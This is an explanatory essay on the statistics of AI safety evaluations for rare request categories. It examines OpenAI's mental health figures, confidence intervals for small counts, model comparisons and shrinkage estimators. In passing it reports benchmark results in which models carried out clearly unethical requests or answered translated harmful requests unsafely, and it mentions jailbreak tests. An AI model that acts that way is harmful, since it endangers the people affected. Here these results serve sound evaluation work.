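# How reliable safety estimates are for rare categories of request to AI models

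## What a safety claim about one request category says

Companies that build AI chatbots test how their models respond to requests that could lead to harm, and several publish the results. They usually give a separate figure for each request category, such as self-harm, extremism or illicit drugs, because a model may handle one category well and another badly. The basic measure is the failure rate, the share of responses in a category that break the stated safety policy. Some developers instead report the share that comply, so higher numbers are better.

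Many of the request categories that matter most for safety are rare, so a figure for one of them may be based on only a handful of cases. A figure for the change from one model to the next may be based on many cases from one model and almost none from the other. How much a reader can trust a figure depends partly on the amount of data and partly on exactly what was measured, which developers often don't state clearly.

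OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), posted on 27 October, illustrates most of these difficulties. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The post covers severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. A short companion document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives test scores for 13 categories before and after the update. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.) The headline claim was that responses falling short of the behaviour OpenAI wants had decreased by 65% to 80%. OpenAI makes three kinds of claim, about how common a category is, how a model scores on a chosen test, and how much an update changed the model's behaviour.

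### How common the category is

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. An estimand is the exact quantity that a figure is meant to estimate, including which requests it covers. These two percentages have different estimands because the first counts users and the second counts messages. If a user sends 200 messages in a week and two of them show such signs, that adds one to the first count and two to the second.

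The shares are small, but they represent many people. In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a column from the same week, Casey Newton applied them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and 1.2 million whose conversations indicate plans to harm themselves. OpenAI noted that some users fall into more than one category, so the last two groups together could include anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 million people.

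OpenAI also warned that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement method can substantially change the published number. Even an accurate prevalence figure does not show how the model responded to any of these people.

### How a model scores on a chosen test

The second kind of claim concerns a fixed set of conversations. OpenAI tested two models on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health, using an automated judge (a language model or classifier that labels requests or responses). The judge scored the August model as 27% compliant with the desired behaviour and the October model as 92% compliant, so the measured failure rate fell from 73% to 8%.

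OpenAI selected the conversations for their high likelihood of drawing out a bad response, and stated in both documents that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It sensibly wanted a test with room for improvement, since one on which every model scores 99% cannot show progress. The test therefore measures the share of compliant responses on deliberately hard conversations. Ordinary use contains many easier ones, so the result does not mean that the August model mishandled 73% of users in a crisis.

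How the tests were selected also affects the comparison between models. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Such a set will over-represent the older models' weak points, and the selection did not target cases where only the new model fails. OpenAI acknowledged a similar effect a year later in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It explained that two earlier models' lower scores on a jailbreak test (a test using prompts written to get around a model's refusals) were to be expected, since attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Part of the gap between 27% and 92% may have the same cause, though it is hard to believe that all of it does.

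What counts as a failure is also ambiguous. The post describes the scores as compliance with desired behaviour, while the addendum describes its metric as the absence of disallowed content, which sounds like a lower bar. The addendum gives 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health, and 0.507 and 0.976 for emotional reliance. Truncated to whole percentages, these match the post's figures, so the two documents probably describe the same tests in different words. The self-harm figures do not match, so "the self-harm score" could mean any of at least three results. The post reports a rise from 77% to 91%, while the addendum reports two tests, one on intent (0.874 to 0.933) and one on instructions (0.805 to 0.890).

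Later tests are similar. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open benchmark of realistic mental health conversations, meant to cover more than the emergencies that earlier tests had concentrated on. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, emergencies still make up 28.3% of its 1,215 synthetic conversations, and the benchmark's creators warn that the mix of topics does not match the real frequencies in ChatGPT. As Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* pointed out, simulated conversations are also the basis for the more recent claim that OpenAI's newer models follow policy in roughly 99% of responses about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

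### How much an update changed behaviour

A claim about change needs both treated data, the cases that received the change under study, and control data, the cases that did not. The change may be a new model, a safeguard or a refusal. For the October update, the treated data are the new model's responses, and the control data are responses from whichever older model it is compared with.

OpenAI published two such claims for mental health. In challenging conversations from recent real use of ChatGPT, the new model gave 65% fewer non-compliant responses than the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. Clinicians who reviewed responses to challenging conversations found 39% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o (n=677). The comparisons involve different older models, conversations and graders, so one percentage can't be used to confirm or correct the other.

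The table sets out the claims for all three categories. The fall in failures on the test is a calculation from the published scores.

| Category | Weekly users | Test score, August to October | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in failures in use | Fall in expert review, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% (n=677) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% (n=630) |
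| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% (n=507) |

Self-harm improved least on the test and most in the expert review, so which category gained most from the update depends on the measure. OpenAI attributed the 65% figure for self-harm in real use to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together, so, unlike the other figures, it does not estimate the effect of the model alone.

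All these reductions are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the starting failure rates in traffic, which are needed to estimate how many people received a bad response. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out the usual calculation, which multiplies the volume of queries by the estimated failure probability to get the expected number of incidents. The paper estimated that probability from 90 prompts, with 9,000 responses per model. The multiplication is valid if the prompts resemble the queries that make up the volume. OpenAI's test conversations do not, because OpenAI picked them for their difficulty. Multiplying the test's 8% failure rate by 560,000 weekly users gives about 45,000, which is therefore not a meaningful estimate of how many people received a bad response.

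Estimating the number of bad conversations requires the failure rate in traffic, and a 65% reduction is compatible with almost any failure rate. The rate might have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 560,000 users had one relevant conversation a week, there would still be about 19,600 bad conversations a week at a rate of 3.5%, or about 196 at 0.035%.

### When the test and the traffic disagree

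Results on a test of hard cases may not move in the same direction as behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update, includes a test in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model. On self-harm, the share of compliant messages fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI described the fall as statistically significant, meaning that chance would not easily explain it. During online experimentation, however, the company observed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It released the model and committed to investigating the disparity.

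The simulated users may have created situations that real users rarely do, or the online experiment may have contained too few self-harm conversations to reveal an increase. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and the system card does not report how many such messages the experiment included. Without that count, "we did not observe an increase" is weak reassurance.

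According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of existing safety tests, found that 94% of them acknowledge some uncertainty, typically through disclaimers, but that they offer no more than a disclaimer about scope when it comes to inferring deployment risk from a score. The review suggests treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. That is reasonable for a test made of ordinary prompts, since the public will find failures that the test's designers missed. For tests like OpenAI's, the adjustment seems to be in the wrong direction, because conversations chosen because models fail on them should produce a higher failure rate than typical traffic, although they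 could still miss failures peculiar to a new model.

### Sampling variation

Suppose the estimand is clear. A figure from a sample will still differ from the true value by chance, because another sample would have contained other conversations. This is sampling variation, and the standard error measures its typical size. For a proportion p that comes from n independent cases,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

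Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval, a range computed by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With 1,000 conversations and a score of 92%, the standard error is 0.86 percentage points, and the interval runs from 90.3% to 93.7%. For the August model's 27%, it runs from 24.2% to 29.8%. OpenAI printed no intervals beside these scores, but this matters little here because chance cannot account for a difference of 65 points.

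An interval also depends on which quantity is being estimated. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, explains that the simple formula gives valid intervals for the larger population but needlessly wide ones for the fixed benchmark, where the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. In OpenAI's case, the wider population would be all the conversations the company might have selected by the same rule. Those are all hard, so narrowing the interval would not make the 92%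 apply to everyday use.

Smaller differences are harder to distinguish from chance. Extremism was the only one of the 13 categories in the OpenAI addendum whose score fell, from 93.3% to 92.5%. The addendum gives no sample sizes. If the two models were tested on separate samples, each sample would have needed roughly 7,900 conversations for a gap of 0.8 points to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Testing both models on the same conversations can reduce that number, by an amount that depends on how often they fail on the same ones.

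The real samples may be much smaller. In the August 2026 system card, six models' extremism scores are all 94.3%, 92.5% or 90.6%, which match 50, 49 and 48 successes out of 53. OpenAI does not state the size of the set, so 53 is an inference. In a set of that size, one conversation would change the score by almost two points, and the 95% interval around 92.5% would extend about seven points in each direction. The new model scored 90.6% and its predecessor 94.3%, which would be a difference of two failures in 53 conversations. OpenAI reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

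For a comparison, the uncertainty of both sides counts. If the treated cases have failure rate p₁ and number n₁, and the control cases p₀ and n₀, and the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀).

None of these four quantities is available for the expert review of mental health conversations. OpenAI gave n=677 and the 39% reduction, but not the number of responses from each model or either model's failure rate. The sample sizes for the three categories add up to 1,814, and OpenAI said that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so n probably counts both models' responses together, which would be about 338 each if split evenly. If GPT-4o failed in half of its responses, a 39% reduction means a fall from 50% to 30.5%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 27 points. If GPT-4o failed in only 10%, the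 new rate is 6.1%, and the interval runs from slightly below zero to 8 points, so the result would be consistent with no improvement. Because the conversations were hard, the higher starting rate is more plausible, and the improvement is probably real. Readers have to guess at this because OpenAI left out two numbers that would have settled it.

### Two ways for a category to be rare

Some categories are rare because the data contain few requests of that kind. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a RAND analysis, identified 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench, an open benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. About 89 of the 332 (26.8%) concern postpartum depression, about 15 (4.5%) concern suicidal crisis, and three (0.9%) concern psychosis. If each response either passed or failed, a model's psychosis score could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

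The same problem arises in real traffic, even though it is plentiful. At a rate of 0.01%, a random draw of one million messages would contain about 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model failed on 5% of them, the 95% interval would run from roughly 1% to 9%. Narrowing it to one percentage point either side would take about 1,800 relevant messages, and so a draw of some 18 million. This kind of rarity mainly reduces precision. The quantity being estimated remains well defined, and more data of the same sort will bring the estimate closer to it, but slowly, because halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

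A category can also have many responses overall but very few from one of the models being compared. If a new model fails in 8% of 2,000 responses and the old model fails in 20% of ten, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is about 12.7 percentage points. It would be about 1.5 points if the same 2,010 responses were split evenly between the models. Adding 2,000 more responses from the new model to the original sample would leave the standard error at about 12.7 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the old model's ten responses.

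With no control cases at all, the formula cannot give even a wide interval. The October 2025 post mentions that OpenAI had begun to re-route sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If such a router caught every conversation with signs of psychosis, the original models would never answer one again, and further logs would contain no data on their failure rate in those conversations. The logs alone could not show how the change affected those conversations, and any estimate would depend on an assumption about what the missing responses would have looked like. Statisticians call the condition that rules this out positivity, or overlap. It requires that every kind of case under study could have been either treated or control.

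Running the old model again on the same prompts can sometimes supply a missing comparison. OpenAI did this for its new tests of mental health and emotional reliance, which had not existed when the August model launched. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, based its August 2026 mental health evaluation on repeating tests across models, with 157 simulated users holding more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of AI models. Because each simulated user can talk to every model, the models can all be compared on the same users. In real traffic, as Transluce noted, no two users have the same conversation twice. But the evaluation estimates what happens to simulated users, many of whom Transluce designed as difficult edge cases, rather than to real ones. It also lacked one control group, because older models such as GPT-4o remained available to developers but no longer in the consumer apps, so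 Transluce could not test them as most people would have used them.

### Four responses to thin data

Analysts disagree about what to do with a category in either condition. Some would judge it only by its direct estimate, calculated from the category's own labelled cases, so that a dangerous category cannot look safe because similar ones are. Others would borrow information from other categories, accepting some bias to reduce the false alarms and unstable scores that a few cases can produce. A third group would collect more cases in the rare categories, chosen with known probabilities, rather than correct a poor sample afterwards. This keeps the figure tied to the requests it is supposed to describe. A fourth would compare models only where both treated and control data exist, to preserve the meaning of the comparison, and would give no figure elsewhere.

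## The case for judging each category on its own data

The argument for relying only on a category's direct estimate is that a gap in a model's training or filters may affect one category but not similar ones. If a gap affects only extremism, the results for self-harm and illicit drugs will not reflect it, so an extremism estimate that draws on them will tend to hide the failure that a separate figure is meant to reveal. A direct estimate is also easy to check, because anyone with the labelled cases can divide the number of failures by the number of cases, without accepting a statistical model of how the categories relate.

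Failure rates differ widely between categories. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models software tools and asked them to do clearly unethical things at work. When the models' instructions did not mention ethics, the models took the harmful action in 21.2% of trials about discrimination but 6.8% of trials in the category labelled sycophancy. Using the overall rate of 13.6% would understate the discrimination rate by about a third and double the sycophancy rate.

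Ignoring other categories leaves a small sample. Even a large benchmark often breaks down into small parts, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the size of the whole does not make the estimate for a part precise. They recommend treating each part separately. A direct estimate therefore needs a different interval from the usual one, which does not properly reflect how few cases the estimate is based on.

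### Why the usual interval fails

The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the paper's title), which implies that estimates from repeated large samples follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. When failures are few, the estimates do not follow this curve, because they cannot fall below zero and can take only a few values. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed failure rate, so a sample that happens to contain too few failures produces an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

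When a test finds no failures, the standard error is √(0 × 1/n) = 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the sample has five cases or 5,000. Safety tests often find no failures. If a model fails 2% of the time, a test with 50 cases has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding none, and its interval then excludes the true rate. The method's coverage, the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true value, is therefore about 64% instead of 95%.

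When a sample contains only a few failures, the 95% Wald interval for the failure rate can have an impossible negative lower limit. This happens whenever the observed rate is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²), where n is the number of cases. For 30 cases, that threshold is 11.4%, so three failures give an interval from −0.7% to 20.7%.

Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulation in a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 datasets in all, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller datasets. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly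 resampling the observed data, also fell short.

For rare failures, coverage is probably lower than the 92.5% that Bowyer and colleagues report. Their figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and most of those are in the middle of the range, where the normal approximation works best. Failure rates in safety tests are often only a few per cent. Bowyer and colleagues got similar results with narrower ranges and with fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, but none of those fixed rates was as extreme as the 2% failure rate above.

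The approximation works well under easier conditions. In 2026, the job site Indeed published a simulation on its engineering blog with 200 inputs, five model runs on each and a true accuracy of 70%. The normal interval covered the true value 94.7% of the time, against 95.2% for the bootstrap method Indeed recommends. A set of 200 single answers contains about 60 errors at 70% accuracy but only about two at 99%. The number of failures therefore matters more than the number of cases. This is one reason to distrust any fixed minimum sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming one.

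### Intervals for small counts

Three alternatives work when there are few failures. Below, k is the number of failures in n independent cases, p̂ = k/n is the observed rate and z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The difference from the usual method is that the standard error comes from p, and not from p̂, so it does not vanish when the test finds no failures. Solving for p gives

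[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would:

P(X ≥ k | n, p_lower) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | n, p_upper) = 0.025.

If k is 0, the lower limit is 0.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution for the failure rate is

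Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of this distribution are the limits of a 95% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior is right. Statisticians call this combination of a Beta prior and binomial data the Beta-binomial model.

The table compares the methods on three results. The last is the 92.5% score on OpenAI's extremism test, assuming that test has 53 conversations.

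| Failures | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% | 0.1% to 11.2% |
| 1 of 30 | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 16.7% | 0.1% to 17.2% | 0.8% to 16.7% |
| 4 of 53 | 0.4% to 14.7% | 3.0% to 17.9% | 2.1% to 18.2% | 3.1% to 17.9% |

The three alternatives give nearly the same upper limit, which matters most for safety, and the normal interval's upper limit is too low each time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval because both came close to 95% coverage in their simulations, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

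There is still a case for Clopper–Pearson when an interval will serve as an assurance, because it guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, whereas the other two reach 95% only on average. With 30 cases and a true failure rate of 0.5%, a single failure moves the Wilson lower limit to 0.6%, above the true rate. Since 14% of samples contain at least one failure, Wilson coverage is 86%, compared with 99% for Clopper–Pearson. These misses overstate the failure rate, which is less harmful than understating it. The choice among the three intervals matters much less than abandoning the normal interval.

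### When a test finds no failures

A clean result allows a simpler calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
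|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When there are no failures in more than about 30 cases, 3/n approximates the bound well. These bounds are a little lower than the Clopper–Pearson limits above because they put the whole 5% chance of error on one side, which suits a reader who only wants to know how high the failure rate could be. One failure among 100 cases would raise the bound from 3.0% to 4.7%, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and a single failure weakens the case for safety less than readers might expect.

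A ranking by observed rates can therefore mislead. Among cases where a model made a substantive tool call, Bonás and colleagues measured how often it objected in words but still carried out the harmful request. GPT-5-mini scored 0% and Mistral-Large-2512 scored 0.53%, but the evidence for a low rate is far stronger for Mistral. GPT-5-mini's score comes from three cases, which gives an upper bound of 63%. Mistral's comes from three positives in 563 cases, with a Wilson interval from 0.2% to 1.6%.

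The bound also applies only to the kind of request in the test. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open models on 200 harmful English requests and on translations of them. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to the English requests, so the formula puts its failure rate on similar English requests below 1.5%. On the translations, it gave unsafe answers 13.7% of the time. This doesn't contradict the bound, which covered only English requests.

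### Comparing two models

The normal approximation causes similar trouble when we estimate the difference between two failure rates. Suppose an old model fails on eight of 100 prompts in a category, and a new model fails on two of 100 different prompts from the same category. The improvement is six percentage points, and the usual formula gives an interval from 0.02 to 11.98 points. The interval barely excludes zero, so a developer could announce a statistically significant improvement.

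A better interval, which Newcombe proposed in 1998, combines the Wilson limits of the two models. If the old model has observed rate p₀ and Wilson limits l₀ and u₀, and the new model has p₁, l₁ and u₁, the interval for p₀ − p₁ runs from

(p₀ − p₁) − √((p₀ − l₀)² + (u₁ − p₁)²) to (p₀ − p₁) + √((u₀ − p₀)² + (p₁ − l₁)²).

In this example the interval is −0.3 to 13.1 points, which includes zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version that is easier to program. The analyst draws a few thousand values from each model's Beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences. The same draws give the probability that the new model fails less often, which is about 97% here. That probability is more informative than calling a result so close to the threshold "significant" or "not significant".

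Running both models on the same prompts usually gives a more precise answer, because some prompts are hard for any model and a paired comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. The standard error of the difference becomes

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) − 2c)/n),

where c is the share of prompts on which both models fail, minus p₀p₁. If the new model's two failures are on prompts where the old model also failed, c is 0.0184 and the standard error falls from 3.1 to 2.4 points. Getting the same precision from separate samples would take about 65% more prompts.

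With so few failures, an exact calculation is safer. Only the prompts on which the models differ help show which is better, and in this example the new model does better on all six. If each model were equally likely to be the one that fails, a six-to-none split in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. If the new model had instead failed on two prompts that the old one handled well, the split would be eight to two. A result at least that lopsided has a probability of 11%, so pairing would have gained nothing. Bowyer and colleagues assumed mostly positive correlation in their simulations, which is reasonable for two general models, but that assumption would not hold for a safeguard that fixes old failures while creating new ones.

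The exact calculation also shows that a small test can't detect small changes. A split of five to none has a 6.3% probability of arising by chance, so at least six prompts must differ to reach the conventional 5% threshold. If OpenAI's extremism test has 53 conversations, a new model would have to fail on at least six more of them than its predecessor, a worsening of 11 percentage points, for the change to be statistically significant.

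### How small real categories are

Published safety tests often have categories of about this size or smaller. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection tested its open-weight model Beam on 100 conversations per harm category, 60 with a single user message and 40 with several, and ran each three times. The test mixes harmful requests with harmless ones, which the model should answer. Each category has only 15 single-message prompts per level of harmfulness.

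On average across categories, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, so it failed on 11.1%. A category with exactly that failure rate would have a 17% chance of showing no failures in one run through 15 prompts. A perfect score on those prompts is therefore weak evidence that the category is safer than average. In a separate biology test, Reflection warned that ten tasks limit what its results can show about other tasks.

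Repeating each prompt three times helps less than tripling the number of prompts. Indeed's analysis gives the reason. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, then n prompts with m answers each have the precision of about

nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. At a ρ of 0.9, which is near the top of the range that Indeed estimated on a general knowledge benchmark, 300 answers to 100 prompts are worth about 107 independent cases. At 0.025, the value in its simulation, they are worth 286. A model that almost always refuses a certain prompt, or almost always complies, will be close to the first case.

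Rewording or translating a request does not add a new harmful behaviour to a test set. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 200 original requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including harmless versions for comparison, or more than 1,000 prompts for each original. Each prompt inherits its harm label from the English original, so a subcategory that began with three originals would have over 3,000 prompts but still only three harmful behaviours. The extra variants do help measure how reliably a model handles those behaviours. In a second set that the researchers built in the same way, testing one variant of each template would have missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer. But more variants cannot show how a model handles behaviours missing from the set.

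*Lumen-bench* has 108 scenarios in 11 categories, ranging from 15 on discrimination to five each on autonomy and on avoiding harm to others. Each scenario comes in 60 versions, which combine five languages, six levels or kinds of social pressure and two sets of instructions. A category with five scenarios therefore produces 300 trials per model. If a model takes no harmful action in any of them and the trials are independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. If all 60 versions of a scenario always give the same result, the model has in effect passed only five tests, and the bound is 45%. The right bound lies somewhere between, and the number of trials alone does not determine it.

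Bowyer and colleagues offer a way to estimate it from the data. Their model gives each group of related prompts its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate θ, so that the number of failures among the N prompts in a group follows

BetaBinomial(N, dθ, d(1 − θ)).

The groups behave alike when d is large, but when d is small, a model tends to fail on all of a group or none of it. In their simulations of grouped questions, this method was the only one with the right coverage at every sample size. But with five groups and no failures, the data provide little information about d, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

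More complex statistical methods can also fail when a model takes no harmful actions in testing. Bonás and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how language, instructions and category affect the odds of a harmful action, with a separate baseline for each model. Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, took no harmful action in any of their 6,480 trials. For such a model, the best-fitting baseline is odds of zero, which is minus infinity on the regression's logarithmic scale, a problem statisticians call separation. The researchers had to exclude these three models, so their finding that neutral instructions multiply the odds of harm by 11.5 applies only to the 27 models that failed at least once.

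A direct estimate does not require such an exclusion. None of the three models acted harmfully in any version of the 108 scenarios. Treating the scenarios as independent gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the share of similar scenarios in which such a model would fail in at least one version. This is much less impressive than 0 of 6,480, but it is a usable figure for the safest models in the study.

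### A test that adapts to group size

An evaluator may also want to know whether a category fails more often than the rest. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing whether an algorithm gives a small demographic group fewer favourable decisions than it gives everyone else. The method carries over if request categories replace demographic groups and safe responses replace favourable decisions. The other categories then serve as a comparison, but they do not alter the estimate of the category's own failure rate.

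The test begins with four counts: safe and unsafe responses in the category, and safe and unsafe responses outside it. If all four are at least 30, it uses the normal approximation. If any is smaller, it uses a Bayesian method that extends the Beta interval to four proportions. With equal prior weight on all combinations, their updated distribution is

Dirichlet(1 + n₁, 1 + n₂, 1 + n₃, 1 + n₄),

where n₁ to n₄ are the counts. The analyst draws many sets of proportions from it, calculates the difference in failure rates for each set, and concludes that the category differs if the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero. Applying the threshold of 30 to each count, and not to the size of the group, is sensible for rare failures. A category with a 2% failure rate would need about 1,500 responses to reach 30 failures.

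Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how large a group must be before the test can detect a difference. If 90% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions, before the test can find that it is worse off. By the same arithmetic, if 90% of all responses are safe, a category needs at least 35 responses, all safe, before the test can show that it is safer than the rest. No category in *Lumen-bench* has that many scenarios. Showing that a category is less safe can take much less data. When the overall failure rate is 10%, three failures in ten responses are enough, if there is plenty of data on the other categories.

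When every response in a category below the limit is safe, the only possible result is "no significant difference", so that result should not count as evidence that the category is as safe as the others.

### Whether wide intervals can guide a decision

Even a wide interval can help a developer decide whether to release a model, depending on the failure rate the developer is willing to tolerate. Small samples can reveal a serious problem, although they can rarely rule one out. If the highest tolerable rate is 10%, five failures in 15 cases are enough to stop a release, because the Wilson interval, though very imprecise, runs from 15% to 58%. No failures in 15 cases would not be enough to permit a release, since the interval runs from 0% to 18%.

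Ruling out a high failure rate in a category takes more data than the zero-failure bound suggests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a test needs 299 cases with no failures. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of passing that test. To give it about an 80% chance, the test would need roughly 2,000 cases and allow up to 12 failures. These figures are for a single category and don't account for the false alarms that come from checking many at once.

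Writing and labelling 2,000 distinct prompts in a specialised category may be expensive, even though generating 2,000 responses is cheap. As an example of the cost of expert data, Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. For many rare categories, a developer who relies only on direct estimates will be able to report only a wide range for the failure rate.

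A wide interval is better than a false assurance, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. In practice, people will rely on an informal belief, such as that a model which behaves well on violent crime will probably behave well on extremism. A prior distribution can state that belief openly and produce a narrower interval. Bowyer and colleagues prefer to avoid such priors because the choice can be arbitrary and bias the result, so they treat all failure rates as equally likely before seeing the data. With very few cases, however, their choice also has a large effect. After five safe responses and no failures, it gives an average estimated failure rate of 14%. If the same model fails about 1% of the time in a dozen well-tested categories, few people would believe that estimate, and an analyst who refuses to use data from the other categories has no principled way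 to improve it.

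## The case for borrowing information across categories

The same model answers requests in every category after the same safety training, so its failure rates on violent crime, illicit drugs and self-harm are evidence about its failure rate on extremism. Using the other categories introduces some bias, since extremism may differ from them, but it makes the estimate much less dependent on which few extremism cases the test happened to include.

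Statisticians compare the two effects through the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated samples:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

A direct estimate has no bias, so all of its error comes from sampling variation. With 30 cases and a true failure rate of 5%, its standard error is 4.0 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. An estimate that was two points too high on average, but had a standard error of only one point, would have a typical error of √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 points, making it more accurate despite its bias.

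### How far to move an estimate

Suppose that the true failure rates of the categories are spread around a mean m with variance s², and that one category's direct estimate z has sampling variance d, the square of its standard error. Shrinkage means moving a noisy estimate like z towards a value predicted from the other categories, here m. The analyst reports wz + (1 − w)m, and has to choose the weight w. Averaged over categories, the expected squared error is

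w²d + (1 − w)²s².

The w²d term is the sampling noise that remains, and (1 − w)²s² is the squared bias from pulling each category towards the mean. The sum is smallest when w equals

g = s²/(s² + d),

and its value is then g × d. Since g is below 1, the best weighted average always has a smaller average error than the direct estimate, whose error is d.

If the mean failure rate is 5% and the standard deviation between categories is three percentage points, s² is 0.0009. A category with four failures in 30 cases has a direct estimate of 13.3%. Its sampling variance, calculated at the mean rate, is 0.0016, so g, the weight on the category's own data, is 0.36 and the new estimate is 8.0%. The average squared error falls by 64%, the same reduction as testing about 83 cases instead of 30. The estimate changes less when a category is well measured. With 40 failures in 300 cases, g is 0.85 and the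 estimate moves only from 13.3% to 12.1%.

These gains are averages over categories. If d is the same for all of them, shrinkage improves the estimate for any category whose true rate is within √(2s² + d) (here, 5.8 points) of the mean. A category with a true rate of 20% gets a worse estimate, which makes it look safer than it is. This is the main objection to the method.

### The Fay–Herriot model

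Government statisticians have a similar problem when a national survey reaches thousands of people but only a handful in each district. Their methods for it are known as small area estimation. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, describe the Fay–Herriot model as the most widely used of those that work from each area's direct estimate. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot introduced it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. In place of a single mean, it uses a separate prediction for each area, or here for each request category i:

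zᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, where the sampling error eᵢ has variance dᵢ

θᵢ = xᵢβ + vᵢ, where the category effect vᵢ has variance s².

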